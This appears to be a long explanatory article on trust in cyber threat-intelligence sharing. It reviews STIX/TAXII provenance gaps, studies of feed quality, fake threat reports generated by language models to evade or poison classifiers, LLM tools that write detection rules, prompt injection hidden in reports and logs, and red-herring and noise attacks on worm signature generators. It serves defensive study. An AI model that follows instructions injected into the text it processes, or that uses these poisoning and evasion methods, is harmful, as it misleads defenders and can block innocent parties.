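| Nobody altered the message in transit | Yes, on each encrypted TAXII connection | | Finding out what republishers changed between connections |
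| The sender is who it claims to be | The server, by its certificate; the client, if the operator requires a login | The creator named in the STIX record | Deciding whether the creator really wrote the record |
| The sender is competent and honest | No | Its confidence in its own data | Vetting the sender and tracking its past errors |
| The claim is true | No | The indicator itself, and other people's sightings and opinions | Examining the evidence |

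In 2019, a skilled and honest analyst who recorded the forged bank scans could have logged in to a TAXII server under their own name and sent an indicator that arrived intact but was false. A known liar can also send an accurate indicator, perhaps to build a good record before sending a false one.

In STIX, senders assign confidence scores to their own claims. A rule that blocks everything marked 80 or above therefore tests how confident senders say they are, not whether their claims are true. It filters out findings that honest analysts doubt, but it doesn't stop an attacker, who can give a false claim a score of 100.

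### An indicator passes through two feeds

In a hypothetical case where everybody follows the rules, a cloud provider hosts 300 websites at one shared address, and one of them distributes malware.

1. On 1 March a security company finds the malware. It publishes an indicator for the address with confidence 85 and no end date.
2. Feed B republishes the indicator unchanged. As STIX requires, it keeps the original identifier and the security company's name.
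3. Feed C takes the indicator from Feed B, adds a label and removes the description. Because it has changed the record, it must issue a new indicator with a new identifier, and it becomes the creator. It copies the confidence of 85 without examining the address.
4. A manufacturer's firewall loads Feed C and blocks anything at 80 or above. The manufacturer's staff can no longer reach any of the 300 websites.

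OASIS recommends, but does not require, that Feed C also publish a link showing that its indicator derives from the earlier one. Without the link, the manufacturer sees an indicator that Feed C apparently created with high confidence. The record no longer names the security company or describes what it found. If the manufacturer also loaded Feed B, it would seem to have two sources, although only one company had examined the address.

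The loss matters more when the facts change. On 3 March the provider removes the malicious site, and the security company revokes its indicator. Feed B passes on the revocation, but it applies only to the original identifier, and the security company has no right to revoke Feed C's version. Opinions disputing the original also refer to the old identifier, so they don't apply to Feed C's version. Because that version has no end date, the firewall could go on blocking 299 innocent websites until Feed C acts or somebody at the manufacturer complains.

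An attacker could exploit this chain without lying to anyone. To get one of the 299 websites blocked, the attacker could rent space at the same address and leave malware there for the security company to find. The company's claim that malware came from the address would be true. The mistake would be to treat confidence in that claim as confidence that the whole address should be blocked.

The security company was best placed to prevent the block. It could have named the malicious website's domain or the malware's fingerprint instead of the address, or at least set the indicator to expire after a few days. Feed B could have looked up the address and warned that many customers shared it. Feed C could have kept the link to the original and left the confidence field empty, since it had not assessed the indicator itself.

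The manufacturer could have raised an alert for a person to check, or used a list of addresses that its firewall should never block automatically. It also had the strongest incentive to be careful, because its own staff lost access. The cloud provider knew most about the address but had no role in the exchange. Unless it belonged to one of the sharing groups, it couldn't publish an opinion there and might not have known that the indicator existed.

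### What a digital signature would add

A digital signature is data that a creator computes from a record using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. The signature can travel with the record through any number of feeds, whereas an encrypted connection protects a message only between two machines.

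STIX 2.1 has no signature field among the properties that its records share, and the 2025 draft does not add one. OASIS leaves secure transport to users. One option it mentions is JSON Web Signature, a general method for signing data in JSON, the text format STIX uses. TAXII's specification also mentions it as something implementers could add. Two organisations can agree to sign their indicators, but a recipient can't assume that an indicator from a conforming product is signed or that its own software could check the signature.

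Signing STIX records is also difficult in practice because two copies of a record can mean the same thing but differ in their text. The format allows a republisher to omit a field that has its default value without treating this as a change. For example, one copy may state that an indicator is not revoked and another may leave that field out. A signature computed from one copy will fail on the other, so signers would need to agree on a single way of writing each record before signing it.

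In the example, the security company's signature would still have been valid after the indicator passed through Feed B, if the text was unchanged. It would have failed on Feed C's altered version, and the manufacturer could have refused indicators that weren't signed by a company it knew. Signatures would also stop the false revocation described earlier, if recipients accepted new versions only when they were signed with the same key as the first. But a signature would not have shown that 299 innocent websites shared the address. Signatures verify who made a claim, so they are most useful to recipients that already have a reason to trust some creators more than others.

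### Closed groups, government programmes and open feeds

The standards do not check whether participants are competent or honest, so much depends on who can submit. A closed group, such as a sharing centre for banks, admits organisations it can identify. Members often know one another's analysts, can telephone to ask what evidence supports an indicator, and can expel someone who abuses the group. TAXII supports this arrangement because one server can give each trust group its own area with separate access rules.

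Membership in a sharing group discourages deliberate false reports. But forged evidence can still fool members, who may check less carefully because they trust one another, and an intruder who steals a member's password can send reports that the others are likely to trust. The protection also weakens once an indicator leaves the group, because outsiders may trust it as much as they trust the group without knowing which member supplied it.

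The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing programme, which began in 2016, used STIX and TAXII to pass on companies' submissions, and withheld a submitter's name unless the company agreed to disclose it. This anonymity can help a government collect indicators from companies that would otherwise stay silent about an attack to avoid alarming customers. But recipients can't tell whether ten indicators came from ten companies or one, or learn that one submitter is usually wrong. The programme's operator knows who submitted what, so it would have to check this for them. It could also give each submitter a lasting pseudonym so that recipients could track that submitter's errors, though a distinctive set of indicators might reveal the company's identity.

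Open community feeds such as AbuseIPDB and those of abuse.ch accept reports from a much wider public. Attackers can therefore submit false reports most easily to these feeds, and can see whether the reports worked. But victims can also look themselves up, find the accusation and ask for its removal. The owner of an address on a closed group's list may be unable to do this, so the group needs some other way for outsiders to challenge a listing.

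### How accurate, late and different feeds are

To test whether feeds deserve the trust that automated products give them, Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019) compared 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight of file fingerprints in *Reading the Tea Leaves*. They measured how much each feed contributed that others lacked, how quickly it listed threats, and how much of a threat it covered. Most feeds had little in common. Nobody has a complete list of malicious addresses to check the feeds against, so the researchers tested accuracy indirectly, by looking for entries that were probably mistakes. These included addresses that no one could reach on the public internet, and addresses belonging to popular websites or to content delivery networks, which serve many customers' sites from shared machines. Some of the feeds contained such entries, which makes the shared cloud address in the example a realistic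 worry.

Griffioen, Booij and Doerr (2020), in *Quality Evaluation of Cyber Threat Intelligence Feeds*, followed 17 open feeds for 14 months and another seven for seven months. Most indicators had been active for at least 20 days before a feed listed them. Blocking the listed addresses could also cut off large numbers of harmless sites. A late listing can miss the attack while it is happening and then block whoever uses the address next.

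Paying for a feed does not necessarily solve these problems. In *A Different Cup of TI?* (2020), Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues compared the indicators of two leading commercial vendors with each other and with four large open feeds, and found almost no overlap. Even for 22 groups of attackers that both vendors said they tracked, the average overlap was 2.5% to 4.0%. When both vendors listed an indicator, one listed it a month later than the other on average.

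Feeds with low overlap can still be accurate, because vendors have different customers and sensors, and each may see a small part of a very large number of attacks. But low overlap is a problem for the common advice to wait for a second source before blocking. If a company receives 1,000 indicators from one vendor and only 4% appear in another vendor's feed, the company can block 40 under this rule, and the other 960 have to wait. A month's delay would also make many of those 40 useless.

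The absence of a second source is also very weak evidence that an indicator is false. Suppose 80% of a feed's indicators are correct, and a second feed lists 4% of the correct ones and, through its own mistakes, 1% of the false ones. If an indicator is missing from the second feed, the chance that it is correct falls only from 80% to about 79.5%. If it appears there, the chance rises to about 94%.

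This calculation assumes that false indicators are less likely than correct ones to appear in both feeds, but an attacker can make them more likely to. Forged scans sent across the whole internet reach many companies' sensors, while a real attack on one company may reach only that company's sensors. If the second feed listed 10% of the false indicators and still only 4% of the correct ones, finding an indicator in both feeds would lower the chance that it was correct from 80% to about 62%.

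Requiring a second source for every report would therefore give up most of a feed's value and could still admit a widely broadcast forgery. It makes more sense to ask for further evidence when a mistaken block would do a lot of harm, as with a shared address. A completed connection or a copy of the malware is stronger evidence than an unexplained listing in a second feed.

### Sharing threats against AI systems

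*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews what threat sharing would need in order to cover attacks on AI. Besides familiar indicators such as addresses and file fingerprints, it proposes sharing signs of tampering in model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), unusual patterns in datasets, and altered training scripts. It also suggests that tools could compare a model with known malicious ones before anyone uses it. STIX lets users define new types of record, so existing feeds could probably carry these indicators, with the same optional fields for creator and confidence.

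The available sources vary in size and in how well they are labelled. AVID, which accepts entries from contributors, listed 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports. The AI Incident Database, a community-run collection of harms involving AI, had 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents as of March 2026, but few entries include its optional classifications of cause and harm. Krawczyk and colleagues also list public datasets of prompt injections, some with good labels and others with none. One of these datasets is a repackaged copy of another, and its labels for the harder examples are unreliable. Treating the two as independent sources would repeat the mistake that antivirus companies made with copied verdicts.

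To find altered versions of a known threat, they suggest fingerprints that stay similar when a model changes slightly. One method converts features of a model into a string of ones and zeros and counts the positions where two strings differ. An ordinary file fingerprint changes completely after the smallest edit, so it misses altered copies, but it also limits the effect of a false report to one file. Developers often make many models by adjusting the same base model, so with similarity matching, a false report against one could cause a tool to flag harmless models built from the same base.

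Krawczyk and colleagues judge sources by their coverage, labelling and maturity. They discuss poisoning as an attack on AI models, and their proposals deal with collecting, describing and matching indicators rather than detecting false ones. Some of the new indicators would be easier to check than a report of a network scan. If someone reports that a publicly available model file contains malicious code, a recipient can download the same file and examine it in isolation. Hidden behaviour learned in training would be much harder to confirm or rule out.

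## Fake threat reports written for machine readers

Defenders learn much of what they know about attacks from blog posts, security companies' reports, official advisories, forum messages and social media posts. Software converts this prose into indicators, database entries and detection rules. An attacker can therefore plant a false indicator without permission to write to a threat feed, by publishing a convincing article and waiting for a program to collect it.

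### From a sentence to a stored fact

In an invented example, an unknown blogger writes that a criminal group "may have" used the website of a small printing firm to control malware called Nightjar. Software would typically process the post like this:

1. A collector downloads the post and strips out menus, adverts and formatting.
2. A classifier decides whether the text is about security, and discards it if not.
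3. An entity recogniser marks the important names and gives each a type. Nightjar is malware, and the firm's web address is a possible indicator.
4. A relation extractor works out how the names are connected. Here it produces "Nightjar communicates with the printing firm's address".
5. The program stores that relation in a database or turns it into a rule that blocks the address.

The third step is hard because a report also mentions harmless addresses, such as the victim's website or a link to further reading. *Revealing the True Indicators* (2025) describes LANCE, which uses a language model to decide which items in a report are true indicators. People find this difficult too. When LANCE's developers labelled ten reports by hand to test their prompts, they missed or misclassified some indicators on the first pass.

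By the fifth step, the claim has lost the words "may have". It has also lost the blogger's name, the blog's age and anything odd about the writing, all of which a human reader might have noticed. A program that queries the database gets a short statement in the same form as one from an established company's report. STIX's optional fields allow the database to keep a link to the post, but the link helps only if a later program or person follows it.

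### Scoring the source before using it

In *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems*, Khurana, Mittal and Joshi (2018) proposed scoring the credibility of each post before a defence learned from it. They worried about invented software flaws and wrong descriptions of real ones. They also considered that an attacker could falsely call a genuine warning mistaken so that defenders would give it less weight.

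They collected 14,500 posts from security forums on Reddit and had graduate students label a sample of 2,000. They kept the 1,206 posts on which the students agreed well enough, of which 953 were labelled credible and 253 were not. Their system represented the security terms in each post as a point in space, with similar posts close together, and found the centre of the credible posts and the centre of the non-credible posts. A post's reputation score is 1 − *d*₁/(*d*₁ + *d*₂), where *d*₁ is its distance from the credible centre and *d*₂ is its distance from the other centre. For example, a post with *d*₁ = 2 and *d*₂ = 6 scores 0.75.

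A second model used the post's age, length and votes, the trust rating of any website it linked to, and the poster's record on Reddit. On a test set with equal numbers of credible and non-credible posts, the two models together classified 71.5% of the posts correctly. They accepted 26% of the non-credible posts and rejected 31% of the credible ones.

Posts seemed more credible if they were long, linked to a well-known news site or came from an active account. These were among the strongest signs of credibility, and a patient attacker could arrange all three. Older posts also seemed more credible, but that doesn't much help a defender who reads forums for early warnings.

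### The GPT-2 experiment

In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, Ranade, Piplai and colleagues (2021) tested whether a language model could write fake threat reports. They further trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 1,000 security news articles, 16,000 records of software flaws and 500 technical reports about skilled groups of attackers. They then gave it the first sentence of a genuine text to continue. One fake began with a true statement about APT41, a Chinese state-backed group, but then placed the group in Moscow.

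Ten security professionals, with 15 years' experience on average, each judged 28 genuine texts and 28 fakes without looking anything up. They accepted 220 of the 280 fakes as true, or 79%, and 206 of the 280 genuine texts, or 74%. Overall they were right 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. (The paper's text puts the accuracy at 36.8%, but its own table of results gives 47.5%.)

The participants called about three quarters of all the texts true, so the result may be due as much to their habit of trusting reports as to the quality of the fakes. They also weren't allowed to search online, which was the easiest way to check the texts and would have quickly shown that APT41 is Chinese. Most of the fakes combined unrelated products and attack methods, but participants tended to accept them if the sentences read well. The fakes they caught contained more language mistakes.

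Ranade and colleagues also fed fakes to a system that builds a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. One fake was about the SolarWinds hack, in which intruders compromised a supplier of network-monitoring software. It described the hack, rather incoherently, as involving a user clicking an icon. The system labelled the hack a "campaign" and "clicks an icon" an "attack pattern", and joined them with the relation "uses". A query for the hack's methods then returned two entries from genuine reports and two from the fake, all in the same form, so the incoherence of the fake's wording no longer showed.

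The researchers put the fake reports into the system themselves. They didn't measure how often a collector would pick one up from the internet, or whether the false entries changed any alert or detection rule. An article about the study in The Conversation describes how a false report about attacks on airlines' flight data could lead analysts to investigate nonexistent flaws while a real one went unfixed.

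Fake reports have become much easier to write since GPT-2, which needed 23 hours of extra training and still made mistakes. Ranade and colleagues suggested looking for such mistakes as a defence, but current models write fluent security prose from a prompt, with few mistakes to find. Language models now also process some of the reports, so one model may write a fake and another may turn it into a rule.

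### What the 97% and 75% rates mean

*False Alarms, Real Damage* (Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira, July 2025, revised January 2026) considers evasion, flooding and poisoning as separate attacks on software that extracts threat intelligence from text. Evasion here means getting a fake text past the classifier that selects security-related material.

The evasion test began with 11,074 genuine tweets about security. A program picked out the three words in each tweet that mattered most to a classifier, and GPT-4o rewrote the rest so that the tweet was no longer about security but still looked as if it were. One of the resulting tweets is a notice about a software upgrade that contains what looks like the catalogue number of a known flaw. It also uses "RCE", which normally stands for "remote code execution", a serious kind of attack, as the abbreviation for a harmless feature.

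A false positive in this study is a text unrelated to security that the classifier accepts as security-related, not a blocked customer or a harmless file deleted by antivirus software. Shafee and colleagues tested a specialised classifier, built in 2020 to find security tweets, and two general models from OpenAI. They repeated the test with fakes based on excerpts from longer threat reports.

| Classifier | Fake tweets, first prompt | Fake tweets, improved prompt | Fake report excerpts, improved prompt |
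|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised classifier | 87% | 97% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 75% | 81% |
| GPT-5-mini | 51% | 68% | 74% |

The 97% figure excludes the least convincing fakes. Three analysts, who knew that all the tweets were fake, first removed 1,340 that did not resemble security texts. The specialised classifier accepted 9,402 of the remaining 9,734. Counting the discarded fakes as failures lowers the attack's success rate to 85%.

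The researchers improved their prompt by checking how many fakes got past the specialised classifier, which a real attacker may be unable to do. But the improved prompt also worked better against GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, so an attacker could probably refine a prompt against one classifier and use it against another.

In a mixed test, half of the texts that weren't about security were fakes and half were ordinary tweets. The specialised classifier scored a genuine security text above one of these other texts only 52% of the time, barely better than chance, even though the ordinary tweets should have been easy to distinguish.

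These rates don't measure how often a classifier accepts false claims about attacks as true. A relevance classifier checks only whether a text is about security, so it correctly accepts a false claim that criminals are exploiting a certain product, and an attacker who makes such a claim doesn't need to evade the classifier.

The flooding experiment comes closer to testing such lies. Shafee and colleagues took genuine security tweets and swapped the names of products, organisations and flaws for others of the same type, which would turn many true warnings into false ones. The specialised classifier accepted 82% of 23,547 such texts, which the researchers counted as correct answers because the texts were still about security. It also accepted 88% of 110,740 paraphrases of genuine tweets. These figures show how much material could reach analysts, but the researchers did not observe analysts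 handling it.

### Poisoning by assumption

Shafee and colleagues measured evasion directly. For poisoning to work, an analyst must also confirm the fake as a genuine alert, after which the system adds it to the training data. Shafee and colleagues assumed this step, treating the three analysts' earlier judgement that a text resembled a security message as confirmation of a real alert. The analysts had known that the texts were fake and had not been asked whether any claim was true.

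The researchers then simulated retraining the specialised classifier on the 9,402 successful fakes, which they labelled as security-related and added to its training data over seven rounds. They retrained it after each round. Its F1 score, which combines the share of accepted texts that are correct with the share of genuine texts found, fell from 0.93 after the first 500 fakes to 0.57 after all of them. The number of genuine security texts it missed rose from 734 to 5,537.

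The attack required a large number of fake texts. If the training data consisted of the 31,281 original tweets plus the fakes, the final poisoning rate was 23%, and nearly half of the texts labelled as security-related were fake. The F1 score was still 0.90 after 4,500 fakes, a poisoning rate of about 13%. The figures for the fifth round contradict one another, but the overall decline is clear.

The classifier missed many more genuine texts, which is surprising because the poison should have made it accept more. Shafee and colleagues think the wrong labels blurred the difference between the two classes. They also point out that the attack may fail against a classifier that somebody else trains on carefully chosen data.

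### Language models that write detection rules

A relevance classifier only decides what to read next. Newer systems also write detection rules, often in Sigma, a common format for describing suspicious events in computer logs. Software can translate a Sigma rule into searches that run in many security products.

*From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called AutoSigma. It extracts names and attack methods from a report, adds information from public databases, and splits the attack into steps. For each step, it finds similar detection rules in a library of more than 3,600 and has a language model adapt them. A second model scores the draft out of 10 and returns it for correction if the score is below 8, for up to five rounds.

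In a test on 20 blog posts about cloud security, the system used the small model GPT-4o-mini. Every rule it wrote had valid syntax, and its rules fully matched 83% of the rules experts wrote by hand. On five reports about APT41, its rules included about 95% of the indicators. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues have not yet tried the system on live alerts, so its false positive rate on ordinary activity is unknown.

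The AutoSigma paper assumes that reports are authentic and leaves deliberate manipulation for future work. The second model compares each rule with the attack description, so a good rule for an imaginary attack would pass. High accuracy also helps an attacker, because a system that captures 95% of indicators will probably capture an innocent company's address hidden among 20 real ones. If a false report attributes the attack to a known group, AutoSigma adds genuine facts about the group's tools, which could make the rules look better researched than the report.

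The researchers tested reports damaged by random character changes. With 10% of the text altered, the output remained almost the same, with a similarity above 0.98. But a well-written false report has no damaged characters, so this result is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker.

Other accuracy figures vary with the task. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a system that drafts rules from cloud-security reports with 92% precision (the share of its output that is correct) and 98% recall (the share of the right answers it finds). *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral on 350 real reports, and found that their answers were inconsistent and their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

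*CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) tests models on every step from choosing relevant articles to drafting a report that extracts indicators and describes the attackers. According to the review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), the models chose articles adequately, but none met analysts' standards at working out who was behind a complex attack. The review mentions GPT-4-class models among those tested, so stronger models may do better.

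More recent models still add false facts of their own. Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026), in *A SoK for SoCs*, gave three models an analyst's findings about four intrusions and had them write STIX files. The files had to link each piece of software to the technique it served and to its fingerprint, and there were 38 correct links to find. GPT-5.5 found all 38 but wrote 67 in total. The open model GLM 5.2 wrote 73, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 48, 34 of them correct. Every file passed as valid STIX because a format check doesn't detect false links. The test didn't use published articles, and nobody was trying to deceive the models.

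### Injected instructions and human approval

A report can also contain a prompt injection. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that the attacker only has to put text somewhere the system will read it, such as a web page or a database record. The survey cites success rates above 60%, but for general-purpose AI agents rather than systems that process threat reports. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) describes the same danger in logs, where a stranger's traffic can leave text that causes a model to call an attack harmless or recommend no action.

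The experiments on AutoSigma and on STIX files did not include injected instructions, so they give no success rate for this attack. Rejecting every report that contains an instruction would not work well, because genuine reports of attacks on language models are full of text that looks like an injection. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a system that reads such reports and, where relevant, shows what the attack prompt looks like.

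A defence against injected instructions also would not stop false claims. If an article falsely states that an address controls malware, a model that ignores every hidden instruction will still extract the address, because its task is to extract the addresses that reports describe as malicious.

People still approve much of the output. In the system for attacks on language models, analysts review the drafts and refine the signatures. AutoSigma displays its rules for users to review or export. Vasan and colleagues surveyed 18 practitioners who produce threat intelligence and found that only three used language models as a main way of analysing logs. They conclude that an expert needs to review each step.

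Approval gives limited protection against false reports if the reviewer only compares the rule with the report, because the two can match perfectly. AutoSigma produced about 25 rules for each APT41 report when it used GPT-4o-mini, so a team that processed ten such reports a day would have about 250 rules to check. Reviewers who also had to investigate whether each attack took place would lose much of the time that automation had saved.

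### Would a better model recognise the fake?

A better model would probably do well on Shafee and colleagues' evasion test, because a careful reader can tell from the text alone that a notice about a software upgrade is not about an attack. Better models should also catch claims that contradict known facts. *KGV* (2024) combines a language model with a knowledge graph to do this. It breaks a report into separate claims and checks each one, which could expose a report that places APT41 in Moscow.

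The case is different when the claim concerns an event that only the reporter could have seen. Suppose a security company writes that its sensors recorded malware contacting a certain address last Tuesday. A false version could be identical except for the address. The probability that the report is true depends on two things:

odds that it is true = prior odds × (chance of this text if true ÷ chance of this text if false)

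If 90% of reports from similar sources are accurate, the prior odds that a new report is accurate are 9 to 1. A mistake about APT41 might be 100 times as likely in a fake report as in a genuine one, which would cut the odds to 9 to 100, a probability of about 8%. But if an honest reporter and a liar would write the same text, reading it leaves the probability at 90%. A more capable reader can't do better, because nothing in the text distinguishes the two cases.

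A capable model could investigate by looking up who owns the address, searching for other reports or requesting a copy of the malware. However, early reports often have nothing to support them yet. Shafee and colleagues cite an earlier study that found relevant tweets up to 148 days before the flaws appeared in the US government's vulnerability database. A system that waited for that confirmation could have lost almost five months' warning.

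Sometimes only the organisation named in a report can check it. In January 2024 the car rental company Europcar denied that anyone had stolen data on 50 million of its users and said the data offered for sale were fake. Europcar could compare the data with its own customer records, which a model reading the seller's post could not do, however good it was at spotting fakes.

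## Genuine attacks built to mislead the system that learns from them

False accusations would do little harm if every defender could check every report as thoroughly as Europcar could, but an attacker could still mislead a defence with real attacks. A system that learns from these attacks uses whatever distinguishes them from harmless activity, which can include details the attacker added to mislead it.

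Suppose a criminal puts the phrase "quarterly invoice" in a thousand phishing emails. Labelling these emails as phishing is correct, but a filter that learns from them may treat the phrase as a sign of phishing and block genuine invoices. If the filter comes to rely on the phrase, it may also miss the criminal's next phishing emails, which leave it out. The thousand emails are correctly labelled poison, meaning real attacks whose incidental features mislead the system that learns from them.

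Researchers worked out much of the theory between 2005 and 2008 while studying systems that generate signatures for worms. They could determine exactly which bytes a worm needed to work, so they could tell how much of a learned signature was irrelevant.

### How Polygraph learns a signature

Kim and Karp's Autograph looks for a block of bytes that many suspicious connections share. A polymorphic worm can avoid this by encrypting its code with a new key each time it spreads, so that its copies look different. Newsome, Karp and Song, in *Polygraph* (2005), pointed out that even a polymorphic worm can't change everything it sends, because exploiting a particular flaw in a server requires certain bytes. For example, the worm may need a specific command to reach the faulty code, and part of a memory address to redirect the server to the worm's instructions.

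Newsome and colleagues examined more than 15 flaws and found that nearly all required some fixed bytes. These pieces can be only two or three bytes long, so each of them also turns up in harmless traffic. Their system, Polygraph, therefore looks for combinations:

1. A separate program called a flow classifier sorts connections into a suspicious pool and an innocuous pool. It can use a crude test, such as whether the sender has been scanning the network.
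2. Polygraph picks out tokens, which are strings of two or more bytes that recur in the suspicious pool.
3. It combines tokens into a signature.
4. It uses the innocuous pool to estimate how much harmless traffic the signature would block.

Polygraph can produce three types of signature. A conjunction signature matches any connection that contains all of its tokens. A token-subsequence signature also requires them to be in a fixed order. A Bayes signature gives each token a score, which is higher the more common the token is in the suspicious pool relative to the innocuous one. It blocks a connection if the scores of the tokens in it total more than a threshold.

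In a test with a polymorphic attack on the Apache web server, three samples were enough to produce signatures that matched every further copy. Out of 125,301 ordinary web requests, the Bayes signature wrongly matched about ten, the conjunction signature three and the token-subsequence signature one.

Newsome and colleagues expected the flow classifier to make mistakes, so they also tested Polygraph with ordinary requests, which they called noise, mixed into the suspicious pool. The Bayes method uses any token that appears in at least 20% of the pool, so it found the worm's tokens until noise exceeded 80%. For the other two signature types, Polygraph groups similar connections into clusters and makes a signature from each cluster. It found the worm even when 50 of the 55 connections in the pool were noise.

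### Crafted noise

These requests were a random selection of ordinary traffic. *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) describes a worm that makes the noise itself, by sending one or two fake connections along with each real infection attempt. The fakes exploit nothing, but many flow classifiers would wrongly put them in the suspicious pool because they come from the same machine at about the same time as the real attempt and have similar contents.

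The fakes disrupt clustering because each one shares some random bytes with the worm copy it accompanies and no other copy. Polygraph first merges the connections that give the most specific signature, so it tends to pair each copy with its own fake. The resulting signature requires random bytes that later copies won't contain.

To mislead the Bayes method, the fakes also contain fragments of text found in 5% to 20% of ordinary requests, such as the name of a browser version. The fragments overlap, so an ordinary request with the full text contains many of them, and each one adds to its score. In one test with ten worm copies and ten fakes, such requests scored higher than the worm. The highest threshold that still caught the worm blocked 11.74% of harmless requests, and any higher threshold missed every copy.

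One fake per worm copy makes the suspicious pool 50% noise, well below the 80% that Polygraph could tolerate when the noise was random. With 50% crafted noise, the Bayes signature failed in 90% to 100% of runs. Polygraph's designers had advised generating all three types of signature and using whichever worked best. All three failed together in 44% of runs with one choice of text and 20% with another, so Polygraph was unreliable but still usually produced at least one useful signature. With two fakes per copy, these failure rates rose to 62% and 85%.

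The experiment simulated a single worm, with 45 runs for one choice of text and 20 for the other. Perdisci and colleagues had to write their own version of Polygraph because the original was not public. They suggested counting each byte towards only one token, which would stop overlapping fragments from inflating the score. But an attacker might still succeed with several separate pieces of text, so they concluded that the real solution was a flow classifier that fakes could not fool.

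### What taint analysis can verify

Taint analysis comes close to such a classifier. The defender runs the vulnerable server and tracks all data from the network, which is marked as "tainted". If tainted data takes control of what the server does next, the connection that delivered it was a real attack. The fakes never take control, so this test would keep them out of the suspicious pool. Similarly, running the altered ransomware copies on VirusTotal would have shown that most of them were broken.

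This kind of monitoring slows a server considerably, so it suits labelling samples for a learner better than inspecting all traffic. Perdisci and colleagues also objected that the available methods worked mainly against worms that attack applications, not those that attack the operating system, such as Sasser.

A year after Polygraph, its designers Newsome, Karp and Song showed in *Paragraph* (2006) that an attacker could delay an accurate signature, or prevent one altogether, even if the defender had a perfect test and every sample in the suspicious pool was a real worm.

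### Red herrings

A conjunction signature contains every token that all the collected samples share. The learner can't distinguish the tokens the worm needs from red herrings, which the attacker added and can later remove.

In the randomised version of the attack, the worm's author chooses α red herrings. Each copy of the worm includes each red herring with probability *p*. After the learner has collected *s* copies, the expected false negative rate *F*, the share of new copies that the signature misses, follows in four steps:

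1. A particular red herring is in all *s* copies with probability *p*^*s*.
2. The signature therefore contains about α*p*^*s* red herrings.
3. A new copy matches the signature only if it contains all of them, which has probability *p*^(α*p*^*s*).
4. The expected false negative rate is *F* = 1 − *p*^(α*p*^*s*).

Suppose there are 400 red herrings, each with a 99.5% chance of appearing in any copy, and the learner has 200 copies. Each red herring has a 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 0.367, chance of appearing in all 200, so the signature includes about 147 of them. A new copy contains all 147 with probability 0.995¹⁴⁷, or about 0.48. The signature therefore misses about 52% of new copies, although every sample was a real worm with the right label.

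The formula gives these false negative rates for 400 red herrings:

| Copies collected | *p* = 0.900 | *p* = 0.995 | *p* = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | almost 100% | 85% | 33% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 70% | 30% |
| 200 | almost 0% | 52% | 28% |
| 500 | almost 0% | 15% | 22% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | 1% | 14% |

A lower *p* hides almost every copy at first, but the learner soon discards the red herrings, whereas a higher *p* hides fewer copies for much longer. Misses after *s* samples are highest when *p* = *e*^(−1/*s*), so the attacker has to decide when misses matter most.

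Newsome and colleagues checked the formula with a real exploit for a small web server. The exploit already needed 800 bytes of padding, which they filled with 400 two-byte red herrings. They trained Polygraph on different numbers of copies of the exploit and tested each resulting signature on another 1,000 copies. The measured rates agreed with the formula.

A second version of the attack causes more misses but requires the attacker to know when the defender updates the signature. At first every copy contains all 400 red herrings, so the signature requires all 400. The attacker then drops one red herring, and every new copy escapes until the learner collects a copy without it and removes that token from the signature. The attacker drops another after each update, so the signature misses every new copy until the red herrings run out.

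The 2005 Polygraph paper had already mentioned this attack and noted that the defender would have to generate a new signature after each change. It also predicted that the Bayes method would resist the attack, because a Bayes signature does not require every token to be present.

### What the delay costs

Newsome and colleagues simulated a worm that scans internet addresses at random. The simulation had a million vulnerable machines and a learner that monitored 1,000 addresses. They favoured the defender by assuming that the learner recognised every worm copy it received and that each new signature reached every machine instantly.

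An ordinary polymorphic worm infected 4,990 machines before the learner had the five samples it needed for an accurate signature. With the dropped red herrings, infections rose to about 330,000. The randomised attack reached 305,000 with *p* = 0.999. The 4,990 infections are 0.499% of the vulnerable machines, which the paper misprints as .0499%.

These figures follow from the simulation's formula. With 2³² possible addresses and 1,000 monitored ones, the worm makes about 4.3 million scans for each copy that the learner receives. If nothing blocks them, those scans infect about one in every thousand machines that are still uninfected. After *s* copies, the infected share is about 1 − *e*^(−*s*/1000), which is 0.5% after five copies and 33% after 400.

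More monitoring would therefore help a great deal. With 10,000 monitored addresses, the learner would collect its 400 copies after about 39,000 infections. But this assumes that signatures are distributed instantly, which is unrealistic, and delays help the worm spread. If each new signature took ten minutes to create and distribute, 400 rounds would take almost three days.

### Shorter signatures

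Polygraph is vulnerable to red herrings because it includes every token the samples share. Hamsa, a later signature generator, adds tokens one at a time, starting with those that appear in the most suspicious samples, and stops once the signature blocks a small enough share of the innocuous pool. In the setting with 400 red herrings and *p* = 0.995, Hamsa missed 5% of new copies after 100 samples, compared with 70% for Polygraph. Those rates would correspond to about 10 red herrings in Hamsa's signature and about 240 in Polygraph's.

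Hamsa still can't distinguish a red herring from a token the worm needs, but an attacker who drops red herrings one by one has to guess which ones Hamsa has used. Newsome and colleagues found a way to make Hamsa's choices more predictable, but it required the attacker to get fake samples into the suspicious pool. Taint analysis would block that method, so the two would work better together than separately.

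LISABETH, another generator based on the same approach, resisted an attack on Hamsa in tests with synthetic worms. The thesis *ERASER* describes a signature extractor designed to resist red herrings and the correlated outlier attack, which targets Bayes signatures.

### Correlated outliers

Polygraph's Bayes method resists ordinary red herrings because it sets its threshold to keep false positives in the innocuous pool below a fixed limit. Red herrings that never appear in harmless traffic raise the worm's score without affecting the threshold, so they make the worm easier to catch.

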